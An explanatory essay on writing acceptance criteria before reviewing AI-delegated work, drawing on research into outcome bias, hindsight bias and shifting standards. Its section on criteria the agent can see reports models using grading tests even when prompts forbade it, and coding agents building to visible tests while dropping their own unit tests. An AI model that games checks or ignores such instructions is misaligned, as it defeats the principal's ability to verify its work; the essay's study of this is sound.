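# Writing acceptance criteria before reviewing work delegated to AI

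## What it means to fix acceptance criteria in advance

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that work has to meet before the person who ordered it will accept it. The term is common in project management. VITA's *Acceptance Criteria*, a glossary entry from Virginia's state information technology agency, includes performance requirements among them and refers readers to the Project Management Institute's handbook. People wrote such criteria for contractors and software teams long before they gave work to AI systems. An AI system can return a long report or a working program within minutes or hours, and whoever asked for it then has to decide whether it is good enough. That person can decide what counts as success before or after looking at the work.

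### Terms

The principal is the person who delegates a task and judges whether the result is acceptable. The agent is the AI system that does the work. Economists use the same terms for people in the principal-agent problem, where one person delegates a task to another whose motives differ from their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies that problem to AI, but uses the terms "delegator" and "delegatee", either of which can be a human or a machine.

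The output is what the agent hands back, such as a report, a program or an analysis. The outcome is what happens later, when somebody uses the output, and luck can affect it. If the output is a sales forecast, for example, the outcome is the actual sales. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, uses "outcome" differently, to mean a description of the finished output.

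An acceptance criterion is a condition, test or example that the output must satisfy. The verdict is the principal's decision to accept the output, reject it or send it back. Fixing criteria in advance means recording them before seeing the output, so that any later change is visible.

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) express judging as a formula, simplified here to s = verify(o, z), where o is the output, z is the specification the user has in mind, and s is the user's judgment, which may be wrong. The formula takes z as given, but in practice z is unwritten, and the user consults it after o arrives. Fixing acceptance criteria in advance means writing down part of z before o can influence it.

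### An example: 400 complaints

Suppose that a principal has 400 customer complaints and wants to know their five commonest causes. An agent must read them all and write a report. The principal first writes four criteria:

1. The report names five causes and gives a count for each.
2. On a sample of 40 complaints that the principal has labelled by hand, the agent's labels agree with the principal's on at least 36.
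3. Every quotation from a complaint is verbatim.
4. The report is at most two pages long.

The report reads fluently, lists five causes with counts, and quotes accurately. It fails two of the four criteria because it runs to four pages and its labels agree with the principal's on 33 of the 40 complaints, three fewer than required. It also shows that 120 of the 400 complaints (30 per cent) follow one software update, which nobody had asked about. Many principals would still hesitate to send the report back after learning of this pattern.

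### Conditions, tests and examples

A stated condition is a sentence in ordinary language, like the page limit. It can express almost anything, such as a calm tone, fairness to the customer or no jargon, but somebody has to interpret it. Anthropic advises developers to write "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" rather than "The data looks good", because its automatic grader scores vague criteria erratically. More detail does not always remove vagueness. *Approaching classroom assessment after the NCEA review* (Darr, 2019), an article on New Zealand's school qualification, retells how British examiners tried to write unambiguous grade criteria and, in every subject group, had to define sub-domains, and then sub-domains of those.

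An executable test leaves nothing to interpret when the work is checked, because a program runs and returns pass or fail. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings of the request, and a one-line test with the expected answer for this list shows which one the user meant.

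Such a test covers only the inputs it contains, however, and a more general check can also miss errors. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct work and complete if it rejects incorrect work, so this one is sound but incomplete. The terms apply to criteria of any form. A two-page limit, for example, would be unsound for a principal who could happily use four pages.

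Some qualities have no obvious test. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a criterion from what it calls an assertion, the code or prompt to a grading model that implements the criterion. Brevity, for example, is a criterion, and a word count is one possible assertion for it. A test may also rely on a sample, as the principal's test of the complaint labels does. If the agent's labels agreed with the principal's on exactly 90 per cent of all 400 complaints, a random sample of 40 would still show 33 or fewer matches about 9 times in 100.

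A worked example is an output, or part of one, that the principal has marked as good or bad. It can convey qualities that people recognise but struggle to put into words. However, an example alone does not show which of its features matter. A report of five short paragraphs, for instance, might be marked as good because of its brevity or despite it. Darr, following the education researcher D. R. Sadler, therefore recommends annotating examples and pairing them with a written description. Sadler singled out "threshold exemplars", pieces of work only just good enough to qualify, which show a judge the minimum standard. He also held that descriptions and examples together still depend on the tacit knowledge of whoever applies them.

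These forms are easy to combine. Anthropic suggests giving Claude a piece of work known to be good, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring. In the complaints case, the agreement criterion uses each form. The 40 labelled complaints are examples, the count of matches is a test, and "at least 36" is a stated condition.

### Before delegating, before looking, after looking

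Criteria written before the principal delegates can shape the task itself. Tomašev and colleagues make this a rule, which they call "contract-first decomposition". The delegator assigns a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and keeps splitting any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify until each piece can be verified that way. Similarly, in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build browser games, a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria from the rest of the task description before any game exists. The habit seems uncommon among working programmers. Wang and colleagues report that developers rarely write tests before prompting an AI tool, and that the tests tend to come with the code.

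A principal who has already started the agent can still write criteria while it works, or after it finishes but before opening the output. The output cannot have influenced these criteria, because the principal has not seen it. However, the agent cannot take the criteria into account unless the principal passes them on.

Whether someone writes criteria "before looking" is a matter of degree. The Center for Open Science, which runs a registry for research plans, asks scientists who preregister a study (record its hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data) to say how close to the data they already are. The data may not exist yet, or they may exist but no one has observed them. Others may have seen the data while the researchers have had no access, or the researchers may have access but not yet have run the planned analysis. Similarly, a principal who has skimmed the agent's closing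 message, or heard from a colleague that the report is long, has already had some exposure to the work.

Criteria written after seeing an output don't count as advance criteria for that output, however good they are, but they do count for the next one if the principal repeats the task. EvalGen, a tool built by Shankar and colleagues, allows for this by letting users write criteria themselves, ask a model to suggest some, or grade at least five outputs first. The team named the resulting change in people's standards "criteria drift".

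An AI system can also draft the criteria. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) treats machine-written criteria as candidates until a user selects, edits or ratifies them. On that view, the criteria are fixed when the principal adopts them, so a draft the principal first reads after opening the report comes too late.

### Degrees of commitment

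The same acceptance criteria can bind two principals very differently, depending on how each records them. A private note helps its author remember the criteria but does little else, because the author can edit it after reading the report without anyone knowing.

A dated record preserves the earlier wording of the criteria if they change. *OSF Dictionary*, a glossary for the Center for Open Science's registry, describes how preregistrations can be updated, with a time stamp and every change highlighted. For everyday delegation, an email to oneself or a file with a version history would serve much the same purpose.

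If the record is shared, a colleague who has read the criterion "at least 36" can ask why the reviewer accepted 33. However, a dated record doesn't have to be shared right away. According to *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, researchers may keep a registered plan private for up to four years.

The strongest commitment is a rule that the principal cannot change, but an unalterable text is easy to confuse with an unalterable verdict. A registration on the same registry fixes only the text. Its authors can withdraw it, leaving some basic information behind, but they can never edit or delete it. They can still depart from the plan and document the departure, and the Center for Open Science tells them that a preregistration is "a plan, not a prison". The automated contracts that Tomašev and colleagues propose are closer to a binding verdict. They would pair performance requirements with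 a verification method and penalize breaches without further discussion, though even they would include a clause for renegotiation after unforeseen events.

Criteria in a dated record count as fixed in advance even if they are later amended, as long as each change is recorded with a date and a reason. A private, undated note hardly counts, because later changes to it leave no trace.

### Criteria the agent can see

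A criterion that the agent can read is not only a standard for judging the output but also helps produce it, because the agent can treat it as an instruction. The clearest measurements of this effect come from AI programming. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five fairly small language models 148 hard programming tasks, with and without the tests that would grade the answers. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5 and 24.4 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. With all the tests in view, they solved between 37.2 and 54.7 per cent, a range that includes runs in which the prompt forbade them to use the tests.

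*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found a similar effect with stronger agents on a larger job. Two commercial coding agents rebuilt an existing data table for web pages in a different programming framework, and 222 tests compared the copy with the original. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents passed between 148 and 189. In twelve more runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked but saw only each test's name and result. Eleven of those runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. The instruction also affected what the agents left out. In all three Claude runs without access, the agent included its own unit tests, but it did so in none of the six Claude runs with access.

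Seeing only some of the tests also helps a model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two recent models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher on later requests when they could see the tests from earlier ones. The new tests for the later requests stayed hidden. Some of the gain came from names and conventions that the old tests revealed.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a product built on the effect. The developer writes a rubric, the agent works towards it, and a separate grader checks the result and returns it for another pass if something is missing. Anthropic reports gains in task success of up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. The figure does not separate the effect of knowing the rubric from the effect of the extra passes.

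A criterion that the principal withholds from the agent can check the work but not guide it. Passing it means more than passing a disclosed criterion, since the agent could not have aimed at it, but failing it may mean less. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If the instructions require a program to handle all valid JSON files, an unseen JSON file is a fair test. If they list only the JSON and CSV formats and the hidden test also requires YAML, the agent fails on a requirement it was never given.

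By that rule, the principal in the complaints example should tell the agent about the page limit and the verbatim quotations, but may withhold the 40 labels. If the agent saw the labels, it could copy them, and matching all 40 would then be no evidence of how well it had labelled the other 360 complaints. A four-page report breaks an instruction only if the principal announced the page limit; otherwise the agent has just guessed wrong about an unstated preference.

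### The argument in four premises

The case for the practice rests on four premises:

1. Looking at the output first distorts the principal's verdict.
2. Fixing criteria first reduces that distortion.
3. Principals know enough beforehand to write useful criteria.
4. Written criteria capture what principals want.

These four premises imply that principals who fix their criteria before looking at the work will reach better verdicts than those who look first. The argument needs all four. If looking did not distort the verdict, there would be nothing to correct. If the distortion persisted despite the written criteria, writing them would be wasted effort. If principals did not yet know what they wanted, they would be holding the agent to a guess. And if the criteria did not capture what they wanted, they could apply them faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict.

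In the case of the 400 complaints, fluent prose and a striking discovery would make 33 matches look good enough to a principal who had written nothing down. Because the principal wrote down 36 before the report arrived, accepting fewer is harder. The principal had enough reason to choose 36 matches and two pages without having read any report. The four criteria describe the report the principal needed, although none of them mentions a software update.

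## Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging delegated work

The argument's first premise, that looking at the output distorts the verdict, covers several errors, two of which come from knowing the result. Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision or piece of work by a result that its maker could not have known. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning a result, how probable it was beforehand.

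### One bias without the other

In the complaints example, 120 of the 400 complaints followed a software update. Suppose the agent recommends withdrawing the update and estimates an 80 per cent chance that complaints will then fall, which is the right estimate on the evidence available. The company withdraws the update, and complaints do not fall. The principal still agrees that 80 per cent was right, but now calls the recommendation poor work. This is outcome bias without hindsight bias, because the result has changed the principal's opinion of the work but not their view of the odds.

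Hindsight bias can occur without outcome bias. Suppose the agent only counted the complaints, and the principal alone decided to withdraw the update. When complaints do not fall, the principal becomes convinced that anyone could have seen the plan had little chance of working. The principal's opinion of the report stays the same, because the counts were correct and the agent had no part in the decision.

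Researchers also measure the two biases differently. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a paper on how people adjust their trust in automation, describes the usual procedures. For hindsight bias, participants estimate how likely each outcome is, learn which one occurred, and estimate again. For outcome bias, they rate a decision, learn its result, and rate the decision again. In other experiments, researchers tell each group a different outcome and compare the groups' responses.

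Criticising a decision in retrospect need not involve outcome bias or hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot triggers of cognitive bias in news, counts an article as hindsight-biased if it leaves out the uncertainty that existed beforehand, for example by calling a policy's failure obvious from the start. An article can still report that the critics turned out to be right, as long as it also reports that analysts disagreed at the time.

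The biases can also work together. A principal who decides after the failure that 50 per cent was the right figure will think the agent careless for writing 80. An experiment meant to isolate outcome bias therefore has to hold the odds fixed.

### The same operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) held the facts and odds behind each decision fixed by stating them to participants. In their first case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

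Twenty students rated decisions in 15 medical cases, most of them in pairs that differed only in the outcome. In one pair, the physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students saw both outcomes, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

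Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four had favoured the successful cases.

The original study had a small sample of twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. The original effects for these two cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed. The replication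 used only this scenario, which may produce an unusually large effect. It also had no group that rated the decision without an ending, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a stricter test of outcome bias. The operation killed 8 per cent of patients in the story that ended well and only 2 per cent in the story that ended with the man's death. The physician whose patient died had therefore taken the smaller risk, but still received the lower rating. When the question was repeated in a later wave of the survey, the gap in ratings was 0.60 points, somewhat smaller than the first.

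| Ratings of the physician's decision (−3 to 3) | People | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave | over 2,000 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Most participants in the replication thought that the outcome should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a 5-point scale in every group. They may therefore have meant something else by a good decision, rather than making a mistake. However, 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the outcome. This estimate is rough because the group was so small (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with what the original students did.

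Participants may also have suspected that the physician knew something about the patient that they hadn't been told. That would explain why the effect was larger for physicians than for patients. But it cannot explain the results of another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, in which a fair roulette wheel decided every gamble and the gambler knew nothing that the participants did not. Forty people rated the gambler's decision about 10 points higher after a win than after a loss, on a scale from −30 to 30. They also rated a refusal to gamble 5 points higher when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

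Some other claims about outcome bias have weaker support. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce an earlier finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems. Judging ethics is different from judging quality, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that outcome bias is equally strong everywhere.

### Supervisors judging a search that found nothing

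Evidence from auditing applies more closely to delegation, because supervisors in audit firms routinely grade work they have assigned. An auditor who notices something odd in a client's accounts is supposed to investigate. The extra checks take time, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will uncover a misstatement (an error in the accounts) or an innocent explanation.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 96 audit seniors from one international firm to grade an investigation of this kind. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms, all of whom had evaluated staff before.

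The seniors read about Sam, a junior colleague on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. One division's revenue had grown by about 7 per cent while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated, went well over the time budget, and learned that the division had moved some of its operations overseas. In one version, the move explained the discrepancy and the books were correct. In the other, the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early, which was a significant misstatement. In both versions, Sam had the same evidence when deciding to investigate and responded to it in the same way.

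The seniors rated Sam's overall performance from −5 to 5, where zero meant that Sam had met expectations. In 2019 the average was 3.26 when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam did not. That gap is just under one standard deviation, between the two effects in the bypass replication. The 2016 averages were 3.18 and 1.69. On average, the seniors rated Sam above expectations even when the search found nothing, but only about half as far above as when it found a misstatement.

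The seniors' other answers suggest why. When the search found nothing, they saw less benefit in the hours Sam had spent and leaned towards calling them "lost time" rather than a normal cost of the audit. Seniors who took that view gave lower grades.

The 2019 team suspected that supervisors had forgotten the reasons for the extra work by the time they graded it, so they showed about half of the seniors a note in the budget file describing the discrepancy, citing the relevant auditing standards and listing the additional checks. The average grades were 3.35 and 1.67 with the note and 3.17 and 1.63 without it, so the gap was, if anything, slightly wider with the note. There was weak evidence that the note made seniors readier to see a fruitless search as a normal cost, but their grades did not reflect this. About a fifth of the seniors later misreported whether they had seen a detailed explanation,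 but excluding them did not change the result.

The 2016 experiment also tested other remedies by varying how closely Sam consulted the supervisor during the work and how strongly the client's audit committee backed the auditors. Neither made much difference to the gap. According to IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, the gap persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra checking themselves. These supervisors had accepted the method before they knew the result, and the result still affected the grade, so agreeing on the work beforehand may not be enough.

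A senior asked about "overall performance" could reasonably include what the work delivered, and finding a misstatement is worth more to an audit team than a clean result. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a different idea of performance rather than a failure to apply the researchers' intended standard.

Many tasks delegated to AI have the same structure. A principal might ask an agent to look for security flaws in a program, contradictions in a contract or errors in a spreadsheet. If the agent searches thoroughly and correctly reports that there are none, the principal receives a short, dull output and a bill for the computing time. The principal can then make the same mistake as Sam's supervisors, because this result was not available when the agent chose how hard to look. Since the absence of flaws is part of the output rather than a later outcome, the principal can make the mistake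 on first reading.

### What happens to the person or agent judged

Supervisors who grade this way teach their staff that a fruitless search is risky. NC State, the university where Brazel works, reports that auditors were more likely to reward appropriate checking if their own superiors had rewarded them for it, or if they had worked where junior and senior staff consulted each other freely. This is consistent with the failure of consultation in the experiment, because years in such a workplace may influence a supervisor in a way that one conversation does not.

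Rewarding auditors for searches that find nothing may not solve the problem either. NC State (2021) also summarises three experiments in which such rewards sometimes made auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when there were warning signs. The auditors treated the reward as an unexpected gain and became more cautious about risking it. That explanation depends on human psychology, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI agent to react the same way.

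More generally, paying for results can favour the worse method. Take two bets on a single roll of a die. Bet A pays $1.50 on a one, $2.50 on a two, and so on up to $6.50 on a six. Bet B pays $2 on a one, $3 on a two, and so on up to $6 on a five, but only $1 on a six. A is the better bet because it pays $4 on average against B's $3.50, and it is at least as likely as B to pay any given sum or more. But B pays more than A on five of the six possible rolls. A principal who sees both results and rewards whoever chose the bet that paid more will therefore usually reward whoever chose B, and an agent that wants the reward will learn to choose B.

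In *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, the economist Loewenfeld (2025) derives this prediction from a simple model of outcome bias and registers an experiment to test it with human agents. Some principals can base the agent's bonus only on the agent's choice, while others can also base it on the results.

### Hindsight and the forgotten forecast

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, participants read a scenario and judged the probability of several possible endings. Those who knew which ending had occurred were asked to estimate what they would have said without that knowledge, or what people without it would have said. They gave the true ending a higher probability than people who did not know it.

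The experiment also tested the simplest remedy, which is to set the knowledge aside. Participants were asked to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they could not do it. Knowing the ending also changed which details of the scenario they considered relevant. A principal who rereads a report after a failure can expect a similar effect, such as a caveat on page two now looking like the main point.

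*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), citing a 1991 review by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, notes that the size of the effect differs between general-knowledge questions, real-world events and case histories. Judging an agent's past work is most like judging a case history, so a figure from general-knowledge questions would be a poor guide.

How much a written record helps the principal depends on which form hindsight bias takes. One form is misremembering one's own forecast. Suppose the principal gave withdrawing the update a 70 per cent chance of working but, after it failed, remembers having said 40. A dated note of the original forecast corrects this completely if the principal looks at it.

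The other form of hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable the failure was to anyone. The note is less useful here because it records what the principal believed, not what the evidence justified. The principal can read it, see that they wrote 70, and conclude that both they and the agent missed something obvious. The note is still some evidence against that conclusion, because a careful person who had the same evidence and wrote 70 is a counterexample to the claim that anyone could have seen the failure coming. A record of the evidence would help more, since the principal could show it to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome and ask for a fresh estimate.

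The remedies researchers have tested have had mixed results. In a 2012 visual experiment by Wu and colleagues, showing evaluators how others had reached their decisions reduced hindsight bias. The 2019 auditing team cites this result as one of its reasons for trying the note in the budget file, but the note did not reduce the outcome effect. Aiyer and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2016 result from Sezer and colleagues, who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

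*Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* examined investment decisions in which some participants received advice before making their final choice, and chance then determined what they earned. Advice that removed uncertainty about whether a decision was good could eliminate outcome bias in ratings of the decision's quality, especially after bad results. It did not remove the disappointment, and advised participants were more sensitive to bad results.

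The results differed from those of the auditing experiments, perhaps because this advice already answered the question participants later faced. Sam's note justified the decision to investigate, but did not establish how good Sam's performance was overall. If so, an acceptance criterion would have to state how good the work must be, not just why the agent did it.

### When a result is fair evidence

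Results can be legitimate evidence of quality. Few principals would keep using an agent whose recommendations always failed, and they would be right to stop. To explain when results count as evidence, Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge has all the information the decision-maker had, one more result adds nothing to the assessment of that decision. If the decision-maker knew things the judge did not, a good result is some indication that this private knowledge supported the choice. Results matter even more when the decision-maker has a motive to misrepresent what it knew.

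An AI agent often knows much more about the work than the principal does. In the complaints example, the agent read all 400 complaints and the principal labelled 40. If the recommendation fails, the agent may have misread many of the other 360, so the principal has good reason to inspect those labels rather than assume they are wrong. Once the principal has read the complaints and found the labels correct, the failure adds little evidence about the labelling.

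Results also deserve more weight over a series of similar tasks. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. A player can learn about a deck of unknown composition by drawing from it, but learns nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and returning each card.

One outcome is weak evidence of whether an agent is careful, but several outcomes together are stronger evidence. Suppose that half of the available agents are careful and their recommendations succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and their recommendations succeed 50 per cent of the time. After one success, the probability that an agent is careful rises from 50 to 62 per cent. After one failure, it falls to 29 per cent. After eight successes in ten independent tasks, it is 87 per cent. The principal can use this probability to help decide whether to use the agent again, but it is no reason to revise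 the verdict on a particular report that the principal has already checked thoroughly.

People do not reliably follow this logic, even when the evidence is simple. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the composition of the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. A loss suggested that the unknown deck held fewer red cards, so switching was more sensible after a loss than after a win. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. These students judged the classmate's ability from results that were evidence only about the deck.

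Some failures involve no luck. If a program crashes on an input that the request plainly covered, the program was defective before anyone used it, so a reviewer can mark it down without outcome bias. Marking it down because it failed when the office lost power would be outcome bias.

### Experiments with algorithms and AI

People seem to judge a decision by its outcome as much when an algorithm makes it as when a person does. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), a principal entrusted a risky investment to a human agent, who could choose personally or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, in some cases knowing how the investment had turned out. The investment's outcome strongly influenced these rewards and penalties, and just as much when the algorithm had made the choice.

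*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared people who delegated to a machine with people who delegated to another person. Observers judged both groups alike after good outcomes, but were more lenient towards those who had used a machine after bad ones. This is compatible with Ismagilova and Ploner's findings because they compared using an algorithm with deciding personally. But in both experiments, people judged a human who had handed over a decision. A principal reviewing an agent's report is judging the machine's own work, and might be less forgiving.

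In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, which they attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human. So people may draw weaker conclusions from an AI system's track record than from an identical human one, even though a series of results can be fair evidence.

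### What fixed criteria can change

The date of the verdict matters more than the wording of the criteria in preventing outcome bias. A verdict recorded before anyone uses the output cannot depend on what happens afterwards. Fixed criteria help because they let the principal decide at once. In the complaints example, the principal can count matching labels on the day the report arrives. If the company later withdraws the update and complaints continue, the verdict stands unless the failure exposes a fault that was already in the report.

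Writing criteria in advance helps against outcome bias only if the criteria concern what the agent could know or control. A principal who writes "complaints fall by a fifth within a month" can't judge the work until the outcome is known, and the judgment will depend partly on luck. "Finds at least one security flaw" also depends on luck, because a perfect search of a program with no flaws would fail it. A better criterion would require the agent to test every input form and record how it tested each one.

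The order of reading also matters for searches of this kind, because the agent delivers the finding together with the work. The principal could ask for the record of checks as a separate file and grade it before opening the findings. They would also have to leave the agent's closing message unread until then, because the result will probably be in its first line.

There is much less reason for confidence if the principal already knows the outcome when giving the verdict. Sam's supervisors knew why the checks were necessary, and in some cases had approved them, but the result still swayed them. Stating a wish beforehand does not remove the effect either. In laboratory investment games, principals told human agents how much to risk. They were pleased when agents complied, but they were more pleased with a lucky investment that ignored the request than with an unlucky one that followed it.

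Precise criteria might resist outcome bias better than these experiments suggest. The auditors gave a single overall grade and the investors reported how satisfied they were, so the result could easily influence both judgments. A count of 33 matching labels out of 40, by contrast, stays the same whether or not complaints later fall. A criterion such as "the reasoning is sound" is almost as open to that influence as an overall grade. This argument is plausible, but it rests on how the ratings work, not on a direct test.

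Criteria can also limit hindsight bias if they require forecasts that the principal can check later. "Lists the five largest risks, with a probability for each" produces a record of what the agent expected, and the principal can record their own estimate before reading the list. By contrast, "Mentions every risk that a careful analyst would have foreseen" leaves the principal to decide what was foreseeable after a failure has occurred. Even with the list, neither estimate shows what probability the evidence justified, so the principal may still overrate how foreseeable the failure was.

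No published experiment appears to have tested whether written criteria reduce outcome bias or hindsight bias when people judge work delegated to AI. The case for using them rests on findings about physicians, auditors and investors, and on the fact that a verdict cannot depend on an outcome that has not happened yet. Hiring research does directly test commitment to criteria, but it addresses a different problem, in which evaluators change the standard to suit a candidate they already prefer.

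## Shifting the standard to fit the work in view

Goal shifting means changing the standard after seeing the output in order to reach a verdict favoured for other reasons. Suppose that the principal in the complaints example disliked the software update from the start. The principal reads in the report that the update was at fault and decides that 33 matching labels out of 40 are plenty, but would have seen the same 33 as careless work if the report had cleared the update. Outcome bias depends on a result that the agent could not have known, whereas here the principal is reacting only to the report and can misjudge it before anyone has acted on it.

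### The error in symbols

A verdict depends on both the output and the criteria. In the example, the number of matching labels matters to the aim, but whether the report agrees with the principal about the update does not. A principal who always requires at least 36 matching labels rejects the report whichever side it takes. Goal shifting occurs when the criteria depend on features of the output that do not matter to the aim, for instance when the principal requires 33 matching labels from a welcome report and 36 from an unwelcome one. Two reports of equal quality can then get different verdicts.

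Most standards have several parts, so the weight given to each part can shift instead of the threshold. Suppose two agents do the same task, and the principal scores each report out of 10 for accuracy and clarity. Report A gets 9 and 5, and report B gets 5 and 9. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, A's total is 5 + 4w and B's is 9 − 4w, so A wins whenever w is above 0.5. A principal who would have set w at 0.45 before reading the reports only has to drift to 0.55 to switch from B to A, and either weight is easy to defend.

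Changing the standard, c, after seeing the output is not always an error, since the output may reveal something that bears on the aim. A different error looks much the same from outside. The standard stays fixed, but an irrelevant feature distorts the principal's reading of the work's quality, q, as when a fluent report seems more accurate than it is. Recording the criteria in advance keeps c fixed but does not directly correct a misreading of q. Experiments on biased judgment often cannot separate these two errors, which limits what they can show about committing to criteria in advance.

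### How a sincere judge moves the standard

Shifting the standard usually starts when a principal wants a particular verdict. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as people's greater likelihood of reaching conclusions they want to reach. A principal may want to accept a report because the deadline is tomorrow, or to reject it because they never trusted the agent.

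A wish for a particular verdict can shift a standard that has more than one honest reading, such as "reliable enough to act on", but it can't turn 33 into 36. The principal can find a real reason for the reading that gives the welcome verdict, because whether accuracy matters more than clarity does depend on the purpose. The fault lies in why the principal thought of that reason rather than another, which they have no good way to observe. If they feel impartial, they also have little motive to check.

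People's confidence in their own judgment is a poor guide to how carefully they judged. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each describing one task and how the researcher decided that an AI tool's output was acceptable. Over half described running the code, but only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the methods they reported, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The survey does not show anyone shifting a standard, but a person judging alone by an informal standard could easily do so without noticing.

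### Three hiring experiments

The most direct test of committing to criteria in advance is a hiring study. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to judge applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs.

In the first experiment, participants considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little schooling or well educated with little experience on the street. Participants saw the man and the woman as having much the same strengths (q in the notation above), but differed over what the job required (c). They rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, and did not shift their criteria this way for the female applicant.

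The second experiment changed the job to professor of women's studies. Participants now favoured the female applicant instead, and gave more importance to the credentials she happened to have.

These two experiments suggest that evaluators shift the standard, but only the third tested whether fixing it in advance helps. Some participants rated the importance of the hiring criteria before they learned about the applicant for police chief, and the others saw the applicant first. Those who saw the applicant first favoured the man, but the discrimination disappeared among those who had committed to criteria beforehand.

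This was a mild commitment, since the participants had only said which qualities mattered and were free to ignore their answers a few minutes later. If the result is right, principals may get some benefit even without a binding rule.

This result is fragile, though. The sample was small, and every applicant in this third experiment had the same type of background, so it could not show, as the first experiment could, whether the standard changed to match the man's credentials.

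### What happened in a larger sample

In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, returned to this line of research with a large sample and preregistered predictions. They combined materials from the first 2005 experiment and a 2007 follow-up, in which people led to feel objective relied more on their sexist beliefs.

None of the original effects replicated, and several reversed. Male evaluators now slightly preferred the woman for police chief, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. Overall, the applicant's gender affected neither the traits participants saw in the applicant nor the criteria they endorsed. People who thought themselves objective tended to shape the criteria in the woman's favour, rather than the man's as in 2005. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected the male evaluators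 to discriminate against women.

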